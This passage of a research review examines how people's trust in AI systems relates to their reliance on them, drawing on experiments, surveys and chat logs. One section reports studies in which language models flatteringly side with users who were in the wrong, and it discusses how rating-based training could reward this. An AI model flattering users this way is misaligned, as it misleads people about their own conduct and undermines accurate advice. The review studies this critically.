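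Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each used both interfaces. They edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars exploration. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended one of the papers against possible criticism. After each task, they rated their trust in the model on a seven-point scale.

The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived. They compared the original with the edited version word by word, ignoring very common words, and gave an untouched draft a score of 1. These were the results:

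| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability of the interface | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). Reliance hardly changed and was, if anything, slightly higher. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour.

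The experiment was too small to show that the gap exists. When a test finds no significant difference, the true difference may be zero or too small to detect with that many participants. Readers can tell which by looking at the range of differences that fit the data.

People's reliance scores had standard deviations of 0.21 with the ordinary interface and 0.29 with PaperTrail. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.5, which is a guess, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.05. The true change could then plausibly range from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.12. A fall of 0.08 would mean that people rewrote about one more word in every 12, excluding common words.

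No one had reason to expect a fall that large. With the ordinary interface, trust and reliance correlated at 0.57. If trust affected reliance at the same rate here, the drop in trust in this experiment would have lowered reliance by about 0.05, or a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment with 26 people has only about a one in six chance of detecting a change that small. An 80% chance would have required about 190 people.

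With PaperTrail, the correlation between trust and reliance was only 0.06. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the extra evidence may have weakened the link between them. That is possible, but with 26 people, a measured correlation of 0.57 is consistent with true values from about 0.2 to 0.8, and one of 0.06 with values from about −0.3 to 0.4, so the two ranges overlap.

The reliance score also misses some important behaviour. A person who checks every claim, finds them all correct and leaves the draft alone gets the same score as someone who never reads it. One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to check the draft's accuracy. Adding the word "not" could remove a dangerous error but would barely change the score. The researchers did not assess whether the edited texts were more accurate.

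Even participants who trusted the model less may have relied on it because they had little time to do otherwise. The researchers told participants to aim for 20 minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint" and spent less time checking than they otherwise would have.

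Martin-Boyle and colleagues also point out that people had little chance to learn when their doubts were justified, because nobody told them whether an edit had made the text more accurate. In the Marvin game, by contrast, players who saw each answer's outcome could adjust their later choices. A version of the PaperTrail experiment that gave feedback after the first draft could test whether lower trust affects behaviour once people know which kinds of claim to doubt.

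### Warnings about health questions

The experiment on health warnings by Zhou, Tu and colleagues gives a more informative null result, though for confidence rather than behaviour. The researchers expected fuller warnings to make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model. Average confidence was slightly lower with these warnings, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.97. The plausible range for the effect runs from a fall of 0.35 standard deviations to a rise of 0.07, so a modest loss of confidence is possible, but a meaningful average gain is unlikely.

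Trust fell from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific warnings lowered it more than general warnings did. Explaining why models make mistakes, for instance because they generate text from probabilities, had no clear effect on trust and no effect on confidence.

People's written comments suggest why lower trust didn't make the decision easier. Many concluded that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Someone who has been warned that a chatbot can sound convincing when it is wrong has a reason to doubt its advice about a rash, but still doesn't know whether that advice is wrong.

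The averages may also hide opposite effects. Among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. With the fuller warnings, only people who knew more about the models gained confidence. This was one of three significant results among the ten such comparisons Zhou, Tu and colleagues report, so it needs to be replicated, although its p-value of 0.001 makes chance an unlikely explanation.

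People also rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and using traditional search for each of five tasks. Because these questions named an alternative, they came closer to measuring willingness to use a model again. Warnings shifted preferences towards search by about 0.3 standard deviations for medical questions and for help managing life with a condition such as arthritis. For emotional companionship, the shift was only 0.07 standard deviations, and people preferred the language model with or without the warnings.

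A search engine offers little companionship, so people may have kept preferring the chatbot even after they came to trust it less. Factual accuracy also matters less to someone who mainly wants to be heard. A single score for trust in language models therefore can't predict where people will stop using them, because that depends on the task and the available alternatives.

### Satisfied users and wrong answers

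*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from the spring of 2023 in which people chose between pairs of SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5, the most advanced model OpenAI then offered to outside developers.

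Each person chose between two vehicles five times. The first four pairs varied at random, but everyone's last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task required cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the language model tended to give the 4Runner's figure with the seats up. This error made the vehicle with the most space look like the one with the least.

People using the language model finished faster than people using traditional search, made fewer but more complex searches, and were more satisfied with the experience. Their choices were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied too much on its answers when it was wrong.

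People could be more satisfied despite making worse decisions because they answered the survey after all five choices. Someone who made most of those choices quickly and correctly had good reason to be pleased. The mistake about the 4Runner would lower their satisfaction only if they noticed it, and people who noticed it were less likely to choose the wrong vehicle. Users who are misled by a model are therefore the least likely to give it a lower rating for the mistake.

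This problem gets worse as errors become rarer. If a tool saves a user time on 99 questions and misleads them on one, their overall rating will almost entirely reflect the 99.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues used coloured highlighting to mark parts of an answer that might be wrong. People spotted errors substantially more often and made better decisions, while most other measures stayed about the same. This suggests that designers can reduce reliance on wrong answers without making a tool much slower or less pleasant to use. A company that looked only at ratings of the experience could have concluded that the highlighting did nothing.

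### When reducing overreliance doesn't help

Highlighting was less successful in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, which used law school reasoning questions and jars of beans. They tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and advice with the direct answer removed. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, highlighting and removing the answer reduced overreliance, but people often took longer and their reliance did not consistently become more appropriate.

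The tasks may explain some of the difference. People who see a highlighted cargo measurement can ask about that one fact again, but people who see a highlighted word in a logical argument still have to work through the argument to find out whether anything is wrong.

Clara, the imaginary quiz-taker, shows how overreliance can fall without any improvement in judgement. She followed the chatbot in three quarters of their disagreements, whether it was right or wrong. If a warning made her follow it in only half of them, she would give up two of her right answers instead of three, but correct only four of her wrong answers instead of six. Her overreliance would fall, but so would her score, from 13 to 12.

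The same trade-off affects the choice between sources and explanations in the Theta experiment. Sources alone produced the least agreement with wrong answers, but people accepted more right answers when they also had an explanation. The better choice depends on how often the model is right:

overall accuracy = share of answers the model gets right × agreement with right answers + share it gets wrong × disagreement with wrong answers

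This gives the following scores, if people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the experiment:

| What the response includes | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Both | 51.5% | 62.9% | 74.2% |

People do best with sources alone when the model is right half the time, as it was in the experiment. Once it is right more than about 57% of the time, they do better with both sources and an explanation. At 90%, even an explanation alone helps them more than sources alone, although it produces the most overreliance of the four conditions.

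A similar calculation applies to hedging in the medical experiment. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right. First-person hedges placed at random would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the system was right less than about 74% of the time. General hedges had larger effects in both directions, and the limit for them would be about 57%. These limits are rough because Kim, Liao and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

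Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers would work much better, because they would rarely discourage people from relying on correct ones. To place hedges this way, a system would need a good estimate of when it was wrong, which is harder than adding "I'm not sure" to half its answers.

Both calculations assume that people would treat a more accurate model the same way, but people who found that a model was nearly always right would probably accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. The Theta questions also made people unusually likely to reject right answers, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

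With those cautions, the figures suggest that the balance of errors changes as models improve. If Theta were right 90% of the time and gave both explanations and sources, people would lose about 18 points of accuracy by rejecting right answers and about 8 by accepting wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers could still do more harm if the questions were about drug doses, where one bad mistake may outweigh many rejected right answers. For lower-stakes questions, a designer who tried to reduce only overreliance would be addressing the smaller loss.

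## Experiments that change the agent's manner or identity

People may choose a pleasant colleague for a long project over a more able one who is hard to get on with. If they choose artificial agents the same way, their willingness to work with an agent again is a poor guide to how able they think it is. Researchers have tested this by varying how an agent treats people, what people hear about it beforehand, how it talks and whether it takes their side.

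### Liking a partner

McKee and colleagues used the Coins game to test whether a person's preference for a partner is better predicted by how well the person scored with it or by how warm and competent it seemed. The agents were reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trying actions and repeating the ones that earn rewards, not language models. The game involved no conversation, so participants could judge an agent only by its movements.

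In the first experiment, a player earned a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin was the other player's colour, the other player lost two points. Each participant played 12 one-minute rounds and was paid ten cents a point. After each round, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner seemed. After every second round, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. This was a stated preference, because their answer did not determine their next partner. The third experiment measured a revealed preference by letting participants choose whether to play the next round with the agent or alone.

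| Experiment | Kind of preference | Odds ratio for warmth | Odds ratio for competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (101 people) | Stated | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| Second (99 people) | Stated | 2.63 | 0.81 |
| Third (301 people) | Revealed | 2.10 | No clear effect |

An odds ratio of 2.10 means that each additional unit of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing another round with the agent by 2.1. That would raise the chance from 50% to 68% for someone otherwise undecided. A ratio below 1 for perceived competence means that people liked a partner less when they thought it was more competent but equally warm.

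People also preferred partners with whom they had scored well, but their impressions were the better predictor. In the third experiment, the warmth and competence ratings explained 24% of the variation in people's choices by one common measure, compared with 10% for their score. The ratings still improved the prediction when McKee and colleagues took the score into account. People seem to have cared how a partner treated them as well as what it cost them. One participant wrote of a selfish agent, "Almost felt like he was taunting me," while others felt guilty about taking coins from the considerate ones. (The ratings may partly reflect the preference, since someone who has already gone off an agent may mark it down as cold.)

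The result for competence is harder to explain. A skilled selfish partner takes more of a player's coins, which could explain the result of the first experiment. But in the later experiments McKee and colleagues added two points to every outcome, so participants earned two points whenever their partner picked up a coin of its own colour. A skilled partner could now make them money, yet in the second experiment competence still counted against it. Perhaps people minded losing the chance to collect coins themselves, or disliked being outplayed. McKee and colleagues did not expect the result and call for more research.

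In the game Coins, a partner can use its skill against the player. A chatbot that answers questions about capital cities can't harm people this way, so they have less reason to think worse of it for being competent. The warmth result probably applies more widely than the competence result, but it also came from a game in which a cold partner actually harmed the player.

### What people expect before use

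In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) changed only how they introduced a travel bot. They told four groups that it was modelled on a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", and gave a fifth group no description. Other people had already rated the toddler and the teenager as less competent than the executive and the professional, and the toddler and the professional as warmer than the teenager and the executive. Participants in all five groups then planned a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by exchanging messages with the bot.

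Khadpe and colleagues ran a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a person secretly plays the bot. They hired five customer-support workers to type the replies, using a fixed list of flights and hotels. The workers were assigned at random and did not know which description a participant had read, so the bot performed about equally well for every group. The experiment predates today's chatbots, but it separates the effect of expectations from the effect of performance, which is hard to do with a real product.

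Before and after the task, people answered questions about usability, such as whether the bot would be frustrating or would meet their requirements. This is close to perceived competence, though a capable bot can still be frustrating to use. Afterwards, they also said how willing they were to go on using it and to cooperate with it. All the scores below are out of 5:

| | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
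|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate, after use | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The description that raised people's expectations made them judge the bot less favourably after using it. Both groups found the bot better than they had expected, but the score rose by 1.6 points for the bots with a humble description and only 0.5 for the others. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. A travel bot that can't answer a question about luggage is disappointing if it was described as being like a trained professional, but quite impressive if it was described as being like a toddler.

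Intention to adopt rose and fell with usability after use, so people did not want to keep using a bot they thought was poor. Both their judgement of the bot and their willingness to use it changed while its performance stayed the same. If Khadpe and colleagues had measured only expected competence, they would have concluded that people prefer to work with agents they think are less able.

Warm descriptions raised the desire to cooperate from 3.85 to 4.23 but had no clear effect on intention to adopt. People therefore most wanted to cooperate with the bot described as a toddler, which sounded both warm and not very competent. They also wrote more to bots with warm descriptions, 101 words per conversation compared with 82.

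A second experiment, with about 20 people per description, suggests that expectations have to be very low to increase intention to adopt the agent. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, but between 3.35 and 3.55 for a "young student", a "recent graduate" and the trained professional, with no clear differences among those three.

In a third experiment, 80 people each read one description of the travel-agent bot without using it. Those who read a more competent description rated their interest in trying the bot at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 1.50 for those who read a less competent one, such as "toddler". The preferred description therefore depends on whether researchers ask people before or after they use the bot.

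This also limits what a developer can conclude from the 4.25. Participants used the bot because the experiment required it. Outside a laboratory, most people who read the humble description would have gone elsewhere, and the few who stayed might have been unusually curious or patient. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting users with a competent description and then lowering expectations once the conversation starts, for instance by having the agent say that it is still learning.

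The benefit of low expectations also depends on exceeding them. The hired workers were good at the job, and a worse bot might have confirmed the expectations set by the "toddler" label. The hesitant agent in the trivia game also created low expectations, but it had no chance to exceed them.

### Agents that use people's own dialect

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust and follow an agent more when it talks the way they do. The participants were 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, words and phrases used mainly by LGBTQ+ people in the United States.

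Participants watched two short, detailed videos and answered hard questions about them, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. An agent's suggestions were in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect for the other. Each time, participants chose either to use the agent's response or to answer from memory, whereas players in the trivia game could look things up.

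The suggestions combined a friendly phrase with a moderate epistemic marker. Earlier experiments had found that reliance was easiest to shift when the marker was moderate. Basoah and colleagues had GPT-4 write the dialect versions in advance and kept those that at least four out of five checkers recognised as the right dialect. For Queer slang, GPT-4 imitated well-known performers such as RuPaul.

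The table gives the differences between the dialect agent and the standard English one, measured in standard deviations. Social presence means a sense of connection with the agent.

| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Lower (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Trust | Lower (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Lower (0.20) | No clear difference |
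| Frustration | Higher (0.21) | Higher (0.25) |
| Social presence | No clear difference | Higher (0.23) |
| Forced choice between the agents | Preferred standard English (0.44) | No clear preference |

According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard English agent. But for Queer slang speakers, the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations and could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

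Queer slang made people feel more connected to the agent but did not make them rely on it more or prefer it. Many enjoyed the style, and one wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" However, people can enjoy an agent's company and still doubt its answers. Others found the slang exaggerated or disrespectful, and their reactions may have offset those of the people who liked it.

Among speakers of African American English, the gap in preference was more than three times the gap in reliance. Similarly, in the trivia game, the hesitant agent's manner changed people's willingness to play again much more than it changed their response to a given phrase. People may use a suggestion that is already on the screen because their own memory is no better, even if they would prefer the other agent.

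It is unclear whether these participants thought the dialect agent less able. Some judged its ability by its dialect rather than its answers, saying that it sounded unintelligent or did not use "proper English". Others objected to a machine imitating Black speech at all. One wrote that the agent "sounds like a joke and not natural." A better imitation might satisfy that person, but not someone who feels that the company behind the agent should not use the dialect.

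Basoah and colleagues also excluded from the tests 99 speakers of African American English and 81 speakers of Queer slang who did not think the agent had used their dialect successfully. These participants may have been among the most irritated by the agent, so including them could make the dialect agents look worse. The analysis of the written comments did include them.

In this experiment, satisfaction was the rating most strongly correlated with an individual's reliance. For speakers of African American English, the correlation was 0.29 with the dialect agent and 0.38 with the standard English one. For Queer slang speakers, it was 0.44 with both. The Rel-A.I. study found a correlation of 0.96 between competence ratings and reliance, but it was calculated from group averages.

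Correlations of 0.29 to 0.44 mean that satisfaction accounts for 8% to 19% of the variation in reliance among individuals. Satisfaction is not the same as perceived competence, but these figures are a better guide to what one user will do than the figure of 0.96. People also relied more on whichever agent they preferred, by about 0.2 standard deviations, so preference is a similarly weak predictor of reliance.

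### Agents that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers looked at a form of it that is hard to check, which is approval of what a user has done. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. (They tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.)

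Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes. They read an AI system's reply, which either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other half.

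This is how average ratings of the agreeing agent, and of the conflict after hearing from it, compared with those for the disagreeing one:

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the agent's performance | 6% higher | 8% higher |
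| Trust in the agent's morality | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Trust in performance covers whether the agent seemed capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous, so it is the closest of these measures to perceived competence. The same agent scored higher on both perceived competence and willingness to use it again, but this is not evidence that it gave better advice. In the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to replies that contradicted the forum's verdict. The forum could be wrong, but a developer could not determine that from these ratings alone.

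The preprint's title attributes the difference to sycophancy, but neither experiment included a balanced agent, so the difference could come from people rewarding flattery, punishing criticism, or both. In the live conversations, people rated their likelihood of using the agreeing agent again about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Since that is a 13% increase, the averages must have been roughly 5.3 and 4.7. If a balanced agent had also scored 5.3, the whole gap would be a penalty for telling people that they had behaved unacceptably. If it had scored 4.7, the gap would be a reward for flattery. Adding a third group that talked to a balanced agent would distinguish between these explanations.

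Even the disagreeing agent seems to have scored above the midpoint of the scale, which means many people were willing to work with it again after it had criticised them for eight rounds.

Both explanations lead to the same problem for a developer who uses return intention to measure quality. If telling users they are wrong makes them less willing to return, an agent will score higher when it stops telling them. Cheng and colleagues worry that training models on users' immediate reactions could encourage flattery in the same way.

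Return intention might be a better measure for questions where users soon learn the answer. A user whose chatbot gives her the wrong departure time for a train will find out at the station, and may not ask it again. But if it wrongly tells her that her sister is being unreasonable, she may never find out, and may even take the resulting coolness between them as proof that the chatbot was right.

A researcher could use questions with known answers to test whether people prefer to work again with an agent that agrees with them even when they are wrong. People would first give their own answers, and then one agent would agree with their mistakes while another corrected them. If people were more willing to return to the first agent, their willingness to return would reflect agreement more than accuracy.

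People rated whether they were in the right only after getting advice, so the ratings don't measure how far each agent changed anyone's mind. Those advised by the agreeing agent believed more strongly that they were in the right, but this isn't clear evidence that they relied on its advice, because many people probably thought they were right beforehand. Some people may have relied on the disagreeing agent by accepting its verdict and still not wanted to use it again, but group averages can't show how often this happened.

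The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with 801 people. All the replies came from an AI system, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. This made no clear difference to how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to put things right, so labelling advice as AI-generated may not protect people from flattery.

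The agreeing replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. In the preprint's live conversations, participants mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the agreeing agent as after the disagreeing one, and some called the agreeing agent "fair". Asking users whether advice seemed unbiased would therefore be a poor way to detect sycophancy.

Both versions measure intentions after a single exchange. Participants did not have to choose between the agent and a friend, or between two agents, and the researchers did not record whether anyone came back. A person may enjoy being told once that they were right but tire of an agent that agrees with everything.

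### Thinking of a model as a companion

People's reliance on a model may also depend on what kind of thing they believe it is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed three groups a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while a fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

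The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 across the other groups. It raised ratings of emotional capacities, which included having intentions and free will, from 1.62 to 2.15, so even after watching it, most people did not believe that language models have much of an inner life.

Participants trusted the outputs of language models most after the tool video (4.77) and least after the companion video (4.31), so attributing more of a mind to a model did not mean trusting its answers more.

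Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to new participants and also measured reliance, using the questions from the earlier experiment with the imaginary model Theta. The 604 participants each saw eight of Theta's answers, half of them wrong, and gave their own final answers. Their agreement with Theta hardly depended on the video:

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
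| None | 75.8% |
| Machines | 75.1% |
| Tools | 74.4% |
| Companions | 76.6% |

In an exploratory analysis that compared individuals instead of videos, people who thought language models had stronger cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, while belief in emotional capacities did not clearly predict agreement. It makes sense that a person looking up a fact would care whether a model can reason and remember, not whether it has feelings. But Chen and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who attribute more intelligence to language models may differ in other ways, such as how readily they accept advice in general.

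The companion video raised cognitive ratings but had no effect on agreement. This is compatible with the link between cognitive ratings and agreement because the link is weak. Each extra point on the cognitive scale went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta, and the video raised ratings by about half a point in the first experiment. If those ratings do influence reliance, the video should have increased agreement by only about 1.6 percentage points.

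The experiment was too small to detect such an increase. With about 150 people per video and eight decisions each, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 1.8 points even if every decision were independent. Detecting a 1.6-point difference 80% of the time would require about 1,400 people per video. The result makes a large effect on factual questions unlikely, but it does not show what happens when people seek personal advice from a model they regard as a companion.

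The machine video specifically lowered agreement with responses that contradicted themselves. Half of Theta's responses did so, this time by design. People agreed with 85.2% of the consistent responses and 62.3% of the contradictory ones, but those who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57.1% of the contradictory ones.

This extra caution did not improve people's overall accuracy. Across all the groups, they answered about 45% of questions correctly whether or not Theta contradicted itself. When it did, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Chen and colleagues made right and wrong answers contradict themselves equally often, so a contradiction gave no clue to whether an answer was right. Outside the experiment, the same caution would help if models contradict themselves more often when they are wrong.

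Using Theta also changed some people's opinions of language models. Participants who had seen the companion video rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they had not yet answered the questions, and at 5.41 if they had. Ratings also fell in the tool video group, from 5.33 to 4.79, although there was no clear change across all four groups. As with the travel bot, people's judgement of a system after using it depended only partly on what they had heard beforehand. The travel bot exceeded expectations and its ratings rose, while Theta often contradicted itself, which may have made language models seem less capable.

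## Interviews, surveys and records of everyday use

Most of the experiments so far were single sessions in which researchers chose the questions. In everyday life, people decide what to ask a model, how often to use it and whether to check its answers. Interviews, surveys and chat records offer some evidence on whether people keep using systems they rate poorly, but none of them records both what people think and what they do.

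### Students who trust teachers but ask chatbots

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students recruited through class forums and referrals. In interviews lasting 60 to 75 minutes, the students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering concepts, such as loop current. A person wrote one explanation in each pair and an AI system wrote the other, and either could be wrong. Some pairs had no authorship labels, some had accurate labels and some had swapped labels. The students thought aloud, chose the explanation they preferred and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

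The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors, who knew the subject and had taught it before, but avoided asking them for help because they were afraid of looking incompetent. They expected AI to make things up and be weak at mathematics, but used it often because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option for someone stuck at 2 a.m.

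The researchers conclude that trust depended on knowledge, while reliance depended on ease of access and the lack of social discomfort. The 2 a.m. example also shows how much reliance depends on what else is available. No teaching assistant is awake at that hour, so using AI then doesn't show which source the student would choose in the afternoon.

"Reliance" in this study mostly means whom the students ask, not whether they accept the answer. A student who takes every question to a chatbot but checks every reply uses it a lot without depending much on any one answer. The evidence about habits is self-reported, since nobody counted the students' visits to a chatbot or to office hours. The paired explanations can't fill this gap, because preferring one text to another involves no risk of embarrassment.

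Eight interviews can show that some people trust one source and use another, but not how common this is. The researchers also suggest more broadly that trust and reliance may operate independently. Establishing that would require measuring both in many people and finding little or no relationship between them. Thinking aloud may also change how people work. When Liu and colleagues tried it in pilot tests, unsupervised participants stopped talking and supervised ones found the task more mentally demanding.

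Universities could test this explanation, though, by letting students ask for help anonymously, as the researchers recommend. If fear of judgement keeps students away, more of them should then ask teaching assistants, even if they trust the assistants no more than before. If they still went to the chatbot, speed or opening hours would be a better explanation.

### Surveys of software developers

Surveys reach far more people but collect much less from each. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large one every year, and its *Developer Survey 2026* drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow recruited the volunteer respondents through its site, blog and mailing list, according to *Developers*, a Libnanews article about the survey. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global trends, warns that frequent users of the site are more likely to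 see the survey, so the results may not represent all developers.

Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" Of the 17,464 people who answered, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents and 62.5% used general chatbots. People could choose more than one kind of tool. According to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, 17.2% used no AI tools, so about 83% used at least one.

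Stack Overflow also asked how much people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" as part of their workflow. These are the answers from 14,304 people:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
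| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% a year earlier. Most of that increase probably comes from a change in the answer options. News reports on the 2025 survey describe a question about accuracy. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* says 33% trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, and Tech Brew (2025) says 46% distrusted AI's accuracy, up from 31% in 2024. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have the same opinion in 2026 and still choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output".

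That answer may not describe trust. Lee and See define trust as an expectation held under uncertainty, and a developer who checks everything has removed most of the uncertainty. The total counted as trusting is 87% with the 48% included and 39% without them.

### Do the same people distrust AI and use it?

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33,662 people answered the question "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" Of these, 47.1% said they used them daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% monthly or less, a total of 78.5%. Commentators on the survey often compare the 33% of developers who trusted AI with the 84% who used it or planned to, which includes people who had not started using it.

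Totals like these don't show how many people both used AI and distrusted it. In 2025, 46% of developers distrusted AI's accuracy and only 21.5% didn't use AI. If the same people answered both questions, the two groups of users and distrusters must have overlapped, with between 24.5% and 46% of developers in both. This range is too wide to show whether distrust was more common among users or non-users.

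The 2026 figures allow a closer estimate. If 17.2% of the 17,464 people who answered the question about use were non-users, about 14,460 were users. Nearly the same number answered the question about trust, and only 74 of them chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", so almost everyone who answered the trust question was probably a user. In that case, about one user in eight worked with AI without trusting it for most work tasks.

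Anyone will be able to check this estimate when Stack Overflow releases the full data set, as it promises in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The data should also show how often the distrustful users work with AI. Stack Overflow has so far published one such comparison, in which 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, against 62% of all respondents. A single survey can't show whether favourable views lead people to use AI more or result from using it.

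A smaller survey does link distrust to frequent use. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users named a lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Their frequent use doesn't necessarily mean that they accept whatever AI tells them. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone, and 58% used it with technical documentation.

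Developers also seem to use AI mostly where mistakes are easier to catch. In the 2026 survey, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. A developer who rates AI poorly overall may still have good reason to use it for code she can read and test.

Surveys can also measure something closer to perceived competence. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news article on the results, 96% of working developers used at least one AI tool at work. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years' experience.

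If nearly all the experienced developers used AI, then about half of them used it even though they didn't think it wrote better code than they did. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a tool that writes slightly worse code in a tenth of the time can still be worth using. Once almost everyone in a profession uses AI, the share who use it is also very weak evidence of what they think of it.

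A more basic limit of all these surveys is that "using AI" covers both a developer who accepts every suggestion and one who rejects nine out of ten. A high rate of use is therefore compatible with almost any reliance rate.

### What users say next

Chat records come closer to individual decisions. Biswas and Lin took theirs from ShareChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had made public, and WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT that users had agreed to share. People may be less willing to share conversations about their health or legal troubles, so the collections could under-represent some of the most important questions.

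The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message, for a total of 489,283 pairs, and used a language model to sort the messages. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", "challenging" meant disputing or correcting the answer, and "accepting" meant carrying on without doing either. The remaining messages did not respond to a claim that anyone could check. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs that involved such a claim.

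To test the sorting, one person reviewed 200 messages that the model had labelled as checking and 200 that it had labelled as challenging. The estimated precision, or share of labels that were correct, was 89% for checking and 92% for challenging. Biswas and Lin did not estimate recall, the share of all real checks and challenges that the model found.

The missing figure could change the 28.7%. If a tenth of the messages labelled as checks or challenges were mislabelled, the share would fall to about 26%. If the model also overlooked a check or challenge in one of every 20 messages it labelled as accepting, the share would rise back to about 29%. There was also no second reviewer, so nobody knows how often two people would agree on the labels.

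Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five exchanges about a checkable claim, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common among requests for technical help (14.0%) than among requests for help with writing (5.2%).

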